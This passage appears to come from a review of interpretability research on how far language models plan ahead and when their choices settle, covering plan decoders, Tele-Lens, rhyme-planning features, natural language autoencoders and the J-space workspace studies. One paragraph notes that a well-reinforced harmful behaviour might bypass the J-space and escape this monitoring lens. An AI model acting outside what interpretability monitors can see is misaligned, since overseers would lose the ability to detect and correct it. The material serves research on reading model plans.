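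The researchers first decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations. A probe received the activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. With activations from before the reasoning, a probe with one hidden layer was right for 75.7% of squares on 11 × 11 grids, and a linear probe for 39.1%. The maps were imprecise, with several squares near the true goal also labelled as the goal. Even on the largest grids, the best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average.

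After the reasoning, accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the activations shift from describing the grid to selecting a move. The model may not have lost the map, though, because a transformer can always attend to the grid tokens in its prompt and doesn't need to keep a copy at the three tokens the researchers examined.

They then trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves from the same activations, using 3,000 games for training and 300 for testing. The decoder outputs all ten moves at once. If it output them one at a time, it could use its earlier outputs to predict the later ones. After "right, right, right", for example, another "right" is a good guess on an open grid, even if the activations contain only the first move. Because the decoder outputs the moves together, its prediction for the seventh can't depend on its prediction for the sixth, so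 any structure across the moves has to come from the activations or from patterns learned in training.

The score is prefix accuracy, the share of cases in which the first N moves are all correct. Random guessing gives 0.25^N. The best decoder got the first move right in 41.5% of cases before reasoning and 66.5% after it. Readings taken after reasoning were more accurate for up to four moves. From five moves on, readings taken before reasoning were more accurate, at 7.3% for five moves, 5.0% for six and 3.8% for seven.

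The results for long prefixes rest on few successes, since 3.8% of 300 games is about 11. The success rate is still far above chance, which is 0.006% for seven moves, but chance is an easy baseline to beat. If the decoder got each move right independently 41.5% of the time, it would get five in a row right in only 1.2% of cases, so its successes cluster in particular games. A plan would produce such clusters, but so would straight routes. When the goal lies five squares to the right on an open floor, a decoder given only the goal's direction gets all five moves right. The map probes show that the goal's rough position is available before the reasoning and less so afterwards, which could explain the crossover without any stored sequence of moves. Testing only on routes with several turns would help distinguish these explanations.

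Arghal and colleagues also varied the decoder's size, reasoning that a decoder solving the maze itself should improve as it grows. The two-layer decoder did best overall, and the four-layer decoder did not consistently improve on it. But a larger decoder trained on 3,000 games may overfit, which weakens this control.

Low scores are hard to interpret too. After reasoning, the model gives its move a probability close to 1, yet the decoder fails to predict that move a third of the time. The information must be available to the model by the time it writes the move, so the failure lies in the choice of tokens or layers, or in the decoder. The model reasons again before each later move, so a wrong prediction of the seventh move may mean that the decoder missed the plan, or that the model had a plan and changed it.

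The decoder was trained on the moves the agent made, so it reads only the adopted plan. It also can't show two complete candidate plans. Suppose that from one starting point the agent goes "right, right, up, up" in 60% of games and "up, up, right, right" in the other 40%. The best one-shot decoder would give "right" 60% at each of the first two steps and "up" 60% at each of the last two. It would give the same numbers if the agent chose each step separately with those odds and often zigzagged. The small networks of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues contained information about a second route, but finding it required labels for the route not taken.

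There is also no evidence yet that the decoded plan guides the moves. Replacing activations at the formatting tokens in a single layer did not change the model's choice. The choice changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, at the grid's own tokens or at the token just before the move. Okcu and colleagues also had limited success editing a single layer of the same model. The edits to the Sokoban network, by contrast, produced complete new routes.

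### How far ahead the text is fixed

Most reasoning has no board on which to draw arrows, but an observer can still ask how much of the coming text a model's activations determine. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* tests this with a method called Tele-Lens, on twelve kinds of task. It trains a small adapter to turn the activations h at one token into a prediction about something later:

h̃ = GeLU((h + e_δ) A) B

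P = softmax(h̃ L)

The matrix A reduces the activations to 256 numbers, and B expands them again. GeLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones toward zero. L is the model's own output matrix, which turns the result into a probability for every token. e_δ specifies how many tokens ahead the adapter should predict. Other versions predict the final answer or the total length of the reasoning.

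The study used two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller one that the researchers had trained to reason briefly and decisively on these tasks. They treat the smaller model as an upper limit on how much planning to expect. In the digit-counting task, where the answer emerges only at the end, the answer's decoded probability in the smaller model rose from 0.51 after the second-to-last digit to 0.97 after the last. In Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94. In a puzzle about whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer also became readable only once the model had traced a complete path or loop.

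Upcoming tokens were not much easier to predict. For the next two tokens, the adapter's five most probable predictions included the correct one more than half the time. Accuracy then generally declined through the eighth token, the furthest tested. The adapter predicted further ahead in the counting and loop tasks, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Qwen3-32B's tokens were harder to predict throughout.

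The length of the reasoning was mostly unpredictable at the start. The counting task was an exception, but its reasoning grows with the length of the input, which the model already has. In the loop puzzle, where the length depends on the path between the two points, early predictions were poor. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* concludes that models plan only a short way ahead, taking one local step at a time.

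The early gist of an answer was clearest for questions of common sense and general knowledge, but the answers decoded at the start were less accurate than those the model gave without reasoning. A probe can lose information that the model can use, so this comparison doesn't rule out a more precise early answer. The gist was still useful for deciding when to skip reasoning. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B do this wherever the early signal was very confident, it skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the counting problems, and average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

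Tele-Lens gives a probability for each possible answer, but its labels come from how the run continues, so it doesn't identify separately stored candidates. The token test is also strict, because a model may have settled what it will say but not the exact wording, and an adapter that has to predict the eighth token will then usually fail.

A language model writing rhyming verse can plan a rhyme before it starts the line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They broke its activations into features, which are learned directions that tend to represent recognisable concepts. At the end of the first line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

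Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model use different wording leading up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. It usually also changed the rest of the line to fit the word. The planned word therefore shaped the words before it, as expected if the model works towards a chosen ending.

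This method can separate candidates from the adopted plan. Each word has its own features, whose strengths don't have to add up to 1, so the activity for "habit" provides information beyond the activity for "rabbit". The switch to "habit" when "rabbit" was suppressed also indicates that the model could use the alternative, although it may have strengthened "habit" only after the suppression. The experiment doesn't establish when the choice becomes final. To find out, researchers would have to sample many second lines at each word and check whether the relative strength of the two words' features predicts which rhyme the model writes.

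### A plan described and edited in words

Finding such features takes effort, and someone has to decide what each one means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had language models write the description instead. One model turns a single activation h into a short text. A second model receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. The researchers train the two together to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and report how much of the variation the text preserves:

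FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many texts. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that these systems use ordinary English, whereas earlier feature-finding methods use a learned dictionary of directions that people or models have to label afterwards.

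Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times before the model had written the second line. They edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then reconstructed an activation from each version of the description and used the difference between the two activations to steer the model at the line break only.

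With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit" and most often ended it in "mouse" or "house", about equally often. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit therefore affected the planned word, but crudely. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the new ending broke the rhyme that had made "rabbit" a good plan. The researchers also note that an edit containing "mouse" could simply make that word more likely everywhere.

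A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always answers with an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the formula, then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The edit did not name an answer, but it produced odd answers more often than a random edit of the activations did.

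The descriptions in this example also portrayed the model as weighing odd and even answers without having committed to either. If accurate, they identify both candidates and show that the model hasn't yet chosen between them, which few other methods attempt. The model almost always ended up with an even number, but it could still have been undecided at that point, since a predictable outcome doesn't require a plan that already exists. The describing model could equally have inferred from the mention of odd and even numbers that a choice was coming. A first step in testing this would be to compare its descriptions in runs that end in odd numbers with those in runs that end in even ones.

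The descriptions often contain made-up details, so caution is justified. In the rhyme example, they included quotations that appear nowhere in the prompt. When the researchers checked claims about the input text, general themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. "Rabbit" passes that kind of informal check. A single remark about whether the model has committed to a plan is less reliable, and it can't be checked against the input text.

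### Why the horizons differ

The rhyme result and Tele-Lens seem to conflict, even though they cover similar distances. "Rabbit" is the seventh word after the line break, and Tele-Lens looked up to eight tokens ahead. A feature for "rabbit" counts as a plan wherever the word appears in the line, whether the model reaches it in six words or nine. Tele-Lens, however, has to predict the token at an exact position, so variation in the wording before "rabbit" would count against it.

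The final answers in Tele-Lens can be much further away, since Qwen3-32B's reasoning averaged more than 7,000 tokens. Answers to common-sense questions were still partly readable from the start, so distance alone doesn't explain why some answers appear late. The amount of computation needed matters more. A model can find a word that rhymes with "grab it" in a single forward pass, but counting a long string of digits takes more steps than its layers allow, so it has to write down intermediate results.

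The Sokoban network can plan further without writing because its layers run repeatedly, extending its routes by a few squares at each tick. If a route grows by two squares per tick from each end, a 12-square route takes three ticks, and with more thinking time the network can complete longer ones. It also carries the unfinished plan over from one move to the next. The language model in the grid study can use its own text for this. A decoder that reads three tokens after the reasoning may therefore miss a long plan that the model wrote a few hundred tokens earlier and can look up.

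Tasks also differ in how much an early choice helps. A poet who ignores the rhyme until the last word will often be stuck, and a Sokoban player who pushes boxes before planning may make the level unsolvable. Someone counting digits gains nothing by favouring "even" in advance. Most of the evidence for long plans comes from tasks where an early choice helps, and Tele-Lens's clearest evidence against them comes from tasks where it doesn't. An agent clearing disk space probably falls in between. It may decide early to delete the log file, as the early readings of tool-call decisions would suggest, and work out the exact commands only as it reaches them.

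To separate the decoder's influence from the task's, a researcher could collect several thousand couplets from one model and train a Tele-Lens adapter at the line break to predict the last word of the second line, wherever it falls, instead of the token at a fixed distance. If this adapter succeeds where the fixed-distance version fails, the short horizon in ordinary text is partly due to training the decoder on a fixed distance. Sampling many second lines from each line break would also show how often the model keeps the rhyme it favoured at the line break.

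## Where the comparison with neural decisions holds and where it fails

Researchers who decode plans from language models have borrowed much of their vocabulary from experiments on animals, and some of the measurements look alike. In both animals and models, a choice can settle abruptly, as in the rats' click task and many of the chains of reasoning that Scalena and colleagues studied. Preferences can also reverse before they settle, as with the monkeys in the barrier task and gpt-oss-20b in the grid game. Once a choice has settled, evidence matters less. Late clicks didn't sway the rats, and altered numbers changed a model's answer less often after the commitment boundary than before it.

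The comparison is weakest for late evidence, because the clicks were new information, while the altered numbers were only errors in earlier working. All the measurements of the model also come from forced answers, so they show what it would answer at successive points but not how the network reaches those answers.

### Abrupt settling within a forward pass

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported a similar effect inside the network. The paper started from global workspace theory, which holds that most processing in the brain stays within specialised circuits, while a small part enters a shared workspace that many other processes can read. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes ignition, the expected sign that something has entered the workspace. About 250 milliseconds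 after a stimulus, brain activity either jumps to a widespread, sustained state or dies away. The same stimulus, if just strong enough to notice, can have either result on different trials.

To find out what a model is ready to put into words, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

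J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

scores = softmax( W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

W is the model's output matrix, so each activation yields a ranked list of words it tends to make the model say, now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and the part of the activations it picks out the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, coherent content appears in the J-space about a third of the way through the layers, and the next token replaces it shortly before the output.

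They then gave the model ambiguous input. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the input vector for a country with a mixture of two countries, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A. At every layer, they measured how far the resulting activation lay along the line from pure B to pure A:

s(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

By construction, s is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, s rose roughly in proportion to the share of A in the mixture, so an input with 40% A gave an s of about 0.4. From about layer 38, where the J-space begins to carry content, s stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at some value of α. The experiment covered sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, most activations in the later layers clearly favoured one country.

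This resembles ignition, and Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind after reading a draft. But the two outcomes appeared across different sentences, whereas in people they appear across repetitions of the same stimulus. A model computes the same activations every time it reads the same input, so the same mixture in the same sentence always produces the same outcome. The network had also never seen mixed words in training. It may have pushed an unfamiliar vector towards the nearest familiar concept, which would be closer to correcting an error than to choosing between options. The experiment also concerns which word the model has read, not which action it will take.

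Dehaene and Naccache describe a further experiment that comes closer to separating an idea from an intention. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the J-space direction for France in the later workspace layers made the model less likely to output "France" under both instructions. Removing it in the earlier layers left naming almost intact, but the model failed to avoid the word about five times as often. Finding "France" in the earlier layers therefore doesn't mean the model is about to say it, since the model also needs that representation to avoid saying it. In the disk example, "delete" could appear in the J-space because the model has decided not to delete the log file.

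A choice can also be made without appearing in the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French but went on writing in Spanish. They infer that well-practised processing can bypass the J-space, and warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass it too if training reinforced it enough. An agent that routinely deletes old logs might delete one without the choice appearing in the J-space.

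In a response invited by Anthropic, where Gurnee and colleagues work, Dehaene and Naccache see many parallels with the brain but write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They also question the J-space's apparent capacity of about 25 active concepts, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Many of those concepts are words for the same idea, and later analyses suggested about six ideas in total, with one or two at each layer.

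Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream of them. They consider the evidence for the set strong and the evidence for the stream inconclusive. The distinction matters for reading plans because a change to one item in a unified stream should affect what else can enter. Without that constraint, "delete" and "compress" could each influence different circuits without competing, and the stronger one might not be the plan. Nanda, in the same commentary, reports replicating the core claims on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses but to miss things and give false positives, and he takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain.

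### Input-driven and self-generated change

For any recurrent network, where activity loops back to the units it came from, there is a feedforward network, where activity only moves forward, that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Similar behaviour therefore can't show that a brain and a language model decide in the same way. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, instead compares the internal activity of the brain and the model. It first appeared in August and was heavily revised in October.

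The method describes the activity at each step with a linear equation:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

Here x is the state of the system, reduced to eight numbers in the neural recordings, and u is a known input, such as the clicks a rat hears. The matrix A describes how the state would change without any input, and B describes how the input changes it. If x were a single number with A = 0.9, a state of 10 would decay to 9, then 8.1, and would reach 3.5 after ten steps. With A = 0.93, it would still be 4.8. When A is a matrix, the rate of decay depends on the size of its largest eigenvalue. The preprint calls this size persistence, because the state decays more slowly when the value is closer to 1.

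Two further quantities divide up the change from one step to the next. R² is the share of the variation in the next state that a set of predictors explains:

input-driven share = R²(next state | input)

self-generated share = R²(next state | current state and input) − R²(next state | input)

If the input explains 10% of the variation and the input and current state together explain 83%, the self-generated share is the difference, 73%. Variation that either one could explain counts as input-driven.

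Fitting A and B directly can confuse one with the other, so the author used a method that first estimates the underlying states. On artificial systems with a true persistence of 0.60, this method returned 0.600 or 0.601 at every input strength, while a simpler method's estimates rose as high as 0.671. The estimate became unreliable when the system's state influenced its own input.

The author applied the method to three public sets of recordings and to five language models: three versions of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b. The models read statements that depended on a two-step lookup. For each model, the state was the activation at a given layer over the last 12 tokens, and the input was those tokens' vectors before the first layer.

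| System | Task | Input-driven share | Self-generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex | Wait for an offered reward or give up | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Monkey entorhinal cortex | Navigate between unseen landmarks | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Rat frontal cortex and striatum | Judge which side had more clicks | Below 0.08 | About 0.27 |
| Five language models | Process two-step facts | 0.48–0.56 | 0.26–0.33 |

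The self-generated share was larger than the input-driven share in all three sets of recordings and smaller in all five models. But the models' self-generated share was about the same as that of the rats in the click task. Those two rows differ almost entirely in the input-driven share, which depends on how the researcher defines the input, u. For the animals, u was two numbers derived from the task. It left out everything else the animal sensed and all signals from other brain areas, so some of the change counted as self-generated may have come from outside the recorded neurons. For the models, u was an eight-number summary of the text itself.

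The preprint tested how much the difference in input size mattered. When the input for the two smaller Qwen models was cut from eight numbers to two, the input-driven share fell from 0.56 and 0.58 to 0.19 and 0.20, and both models became mostly self-generated by the same definition. Expanding the orbitofrontal input from two numbers to eight raised its share only from 0.09 to 0.14. With eight numbers in both inputs, the share was therefore still higher in these models than in the rats. The preprint acknowledges that this doesn't make the inputs equally informative, since all eight numbers for the rats came from the time and the offered reward.

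Another comparison tested whether self-generated change increases when a task requires inference. The rewards offered to the rats sometimes changed without any signal, and the rats had to infer the change. In 24 of 31 rats, the self-generated share was higher on trials soon after such a change than on later trials with equally valuable offers. But the median increase was only 0.009, and persistence rose in only 19 rats. The 24-of-31 result concerns inference and is not evidence about commitment. When a statement required inference, the self-generated share rose at most depths in Llama but stayed flat or fell in the other four models. The input-driven share rose at the same time in those four, which could have produced the falls by itself.

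### Persistence after commitment

For commitment, the preprint uses the recordings and commitment times of Luo and colleagues. Persistence rose from about 0.90 before commitment to about 0.93 a quarter of a second after it. At 25 milliseconds per step, this would lengthen the time a disturbance takes to fade by half from about 165 to 240 milliseconds, though the preprint treats only the direction of the change as reliable, not the values. The median increase within a session was 0.016, and persistence rose in 75 of 115 sessions. The rise was larger around commitment than around the start of the sound, but this difference depended on the choice of time windows and was uncertain at the level of individual rats. Because the commitment times came partly from the same neural activity, the preprint presents the result as recovering the earlier finding by another method.

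In the language models, the author looked for the same rise over generated tokens, around the point where the model wrote the answer. None of the 54 tests found a significant rise, and the smallest p-value was 0.07. This is very weak evidence that the rise is absent, because most of the estimates after the answer were positive and their confidence intervals were between 0.5 and 2.9 wide, at least 30 times the increase in the rats. In the stricter version of the test, four models had only 14 to 16 usable answers each, and Gemma had too few to include. A model's generated tokens also become its next input, and the estimate of persistence was unreliable in the artificial systems under that condition. The answers were short, so the test didn't cover models that reason at length.

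The tasks also differed, because a rat has to hold its choice until it can move, whereas a model doesn't need to hold an answer it has already written. To isolate the effect of architecture, the author trained small networks from scratch on the click task, using three recurrent designs and three feedforward ones, including a small transformer. All reached nearly the same accuracy, about 95% when the clicks continued to the end and 93% when a silent delay followed them. The author defined commitment as the first moment when a network's choice probability passed 0.9 and then stayed on the same side of 0.5, which is close to the commitment time that Zhang and colleagues use for language models.

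Persistence rose more at commitment in the recurrent networks than in the feedforward ones. The difference was clearest with the silent delay, where the median change ranged from +0.008 to +0.116 across the three recurrent designs and from −0.017 to +0.003 across the three feedforward ones. If architecture made no difference, all three recurrent designs would rank above all three feedforward ones by chance one time in 20. Without the delay, only one recurrent design exceeded the best feedforward one. The feedforward networks' input covered a stretch of the past, so during the delay it still included the clicks, and the networks did not need to store the choice.

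This control is the best evidence in the preprint that architecture affects how a system holds a decision. It doesn't show that language models lack an equivalent of commitment. A network that can access earlier evidence has less need to keep a choice active, so an observer who treats persistent activity as the sign of commitment could miss a stable plan.

### Time, memory and text

Layers are a poor substitute for time steps. The equation above applies the same A at every step, whereas each layer of a transformer has its own weights. In the preprint's example, an artificial chain in which each stage feeds only the next, the method gave a persistence of about 0.5 when the true value was zero. Gurnee and colleagues point out that stacked layers can perform the same computation as a recurrent network for as many steps as there are layers, so abrupt settling across layers may still serve a similar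 purpose. But a curve over layers doesn't show how long a choice lasts. To measure that, an observer should read the same layer at successive tokens.

Beyond a single forward pass, the recurrence runs through the text, as the model writes a token, reads it back and computes again. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the activations at a single position consist of thousands of numbers. Models still depend on this narrow channel. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on mathematics problems if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly, presumably because it could keep intermediate results in the text instead of the J-space. An observer can therefore read part of the state of a decision in the text, and a decoder should have to add something to what the text reveals.

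Attention can also retrieve activations from any earlier token. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model therefore doesn't need to keep carrying information forward, so the contents of its workspace may change more abruptly than those of a human workspace. When a neural signal for a choice disappears, the animal may have dropped the choice, although brains may also store information briefly in their synapses without sustained firing. A model may still be able to look up a plan at the token where it formed, even after the signal has disappeared from the current token. The observer should therefore decode the earlier tokens too, or block attention to them and see whether the behaviour changes.

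### Noise, evidence and urgency

In the drift diffusion model, noise changes the preference at every step. In a language model, the only randomness comes from sampling each token, apart from small rounding differences between computations. Two copies of a model given the same text therefore have the same option probabilities, but they may still choose differently, and no decoder can predict the random draw. The forced-answer distribution is easier to measure than an animal's preference, which an experimenter can only estimate from noisy neurons.

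Once the model has sampled a token, that token becomes evidence for the next step. A rat's preference for the right doesn't produce more clicks on the right, but a model that slightly favours deletion may write "the file is probably safe to delete" and then, with that sentence in its input, favour deletion more strongly without any new information about the disk. A rising preference can therefore reflect outside evidence, a calculation or the model's own earlier wording, and the probability curve alone won't show which. An agent's tool outputs are the nearest equivalent of clicks, though its commands determine which outputs it receives.

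A language model doesn't need any equivalent of urgency. The monkeys that Thura and colleagues studied saved time by guessing early. A model gains nothing from finishing sooner while it runs, although training may have rewarded short answers. Some models continued reasoning after their answers had settled, which suggests that settling on an answer and stopping are partly separate. A researcher could test for urgency by stating different token limits in otherwise identical prompts and checking whether the model commits at a lower option probability when the limit is tight. Without such a test, an observer shouldn't assume that a given preference is closer to final because the model has been reasoning for a long time.

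Models allow a better experiment than brains in one respect, because a researcher can restart a model from exactly the same state. Suppose an agent is about to receive a list of running programs. The researcher makes two sets of copies, gives one set a list that shows a program reading the log file and the other a list that doesn't, and lets them all continue. If 30% of the first set and 90% of the second delete the file, the evidence changes the deletion rate by 60 percentage points. If the same difference later in the run changes the rate by only two points, the model has largely stopped responding to this evidence. Comparing copies also avoids the possible circularity in the rats' click test.

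### Which terms carry over

The term "option probabilities" applies well to learned models. A researcher can compute these probabilities for any list of answers, regardless of how the network produces its preference. "Commitment time" also applies if it means only the time when a preference stops changing. The preprint could use nearly the same definition for recurrent and feedforward networks because the definition doesn't depend on mechanism. Before calling the preferred option a committed plan, though, a researcher should still check that it lasts across many continuations from the same point.

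"Accumulation to a bound" is too strong a description of how a learned system decides. A jump in confidence may come from finishing a calculation rather than adding up evidence, and there is no sign that a preference becomes final at a fixed level. In the grid game, an observer who treated a probability of 0.9 as the bound would have declared some choices settled too early.

The word "attractor" refers to a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* avoids the term even for the rats, because slower decay isn't evidence of such a return. Its linear equation couldn't describe two competing attractors anyway. With a single number x, a constant input u and A below 1, every starting state ends at the same point:

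x* = B u / (1 − A)

If A is 0.93 and Bu is 0.7, x settles at x* = 10 whether it starts at 4 or at 16. A choice between two options would need at least two such stable points. The closest example in a language model is the ambiguous countries, where intermediate inputs end up near one of two states. Recovery from a planted error might also look like a return to an attractor, but the model may instead have worked out the answer again.

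"Forward sweep" is the most specific of these terms. It refers to the decoded positions that ran ahead of the rats in the maze recordings that Johnson and Redish published in 2007, which Sion draws on. A comparable result in a language model would be a series of future states that a decoder reads in order while the model is still choosing. Information about a single later state or a pattern across layers isn't enough. A model that writes out the consequences of deleting the file and then of compressing it does follow each branch in order, but this reasoning is visible in the text, so the comparison with the hippocampus is unnecessary.

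The recurrent Sokoban networks are closer to brains in several of these ways because they carry an unfinished plan forward in their activations and contain routes that suppress one another. Their plans can also develop while the board stays the same. A researcher could look for attractors during that time by slightly weakening the leading route at different ticks and seeing whether it recovers or a rival takes over.
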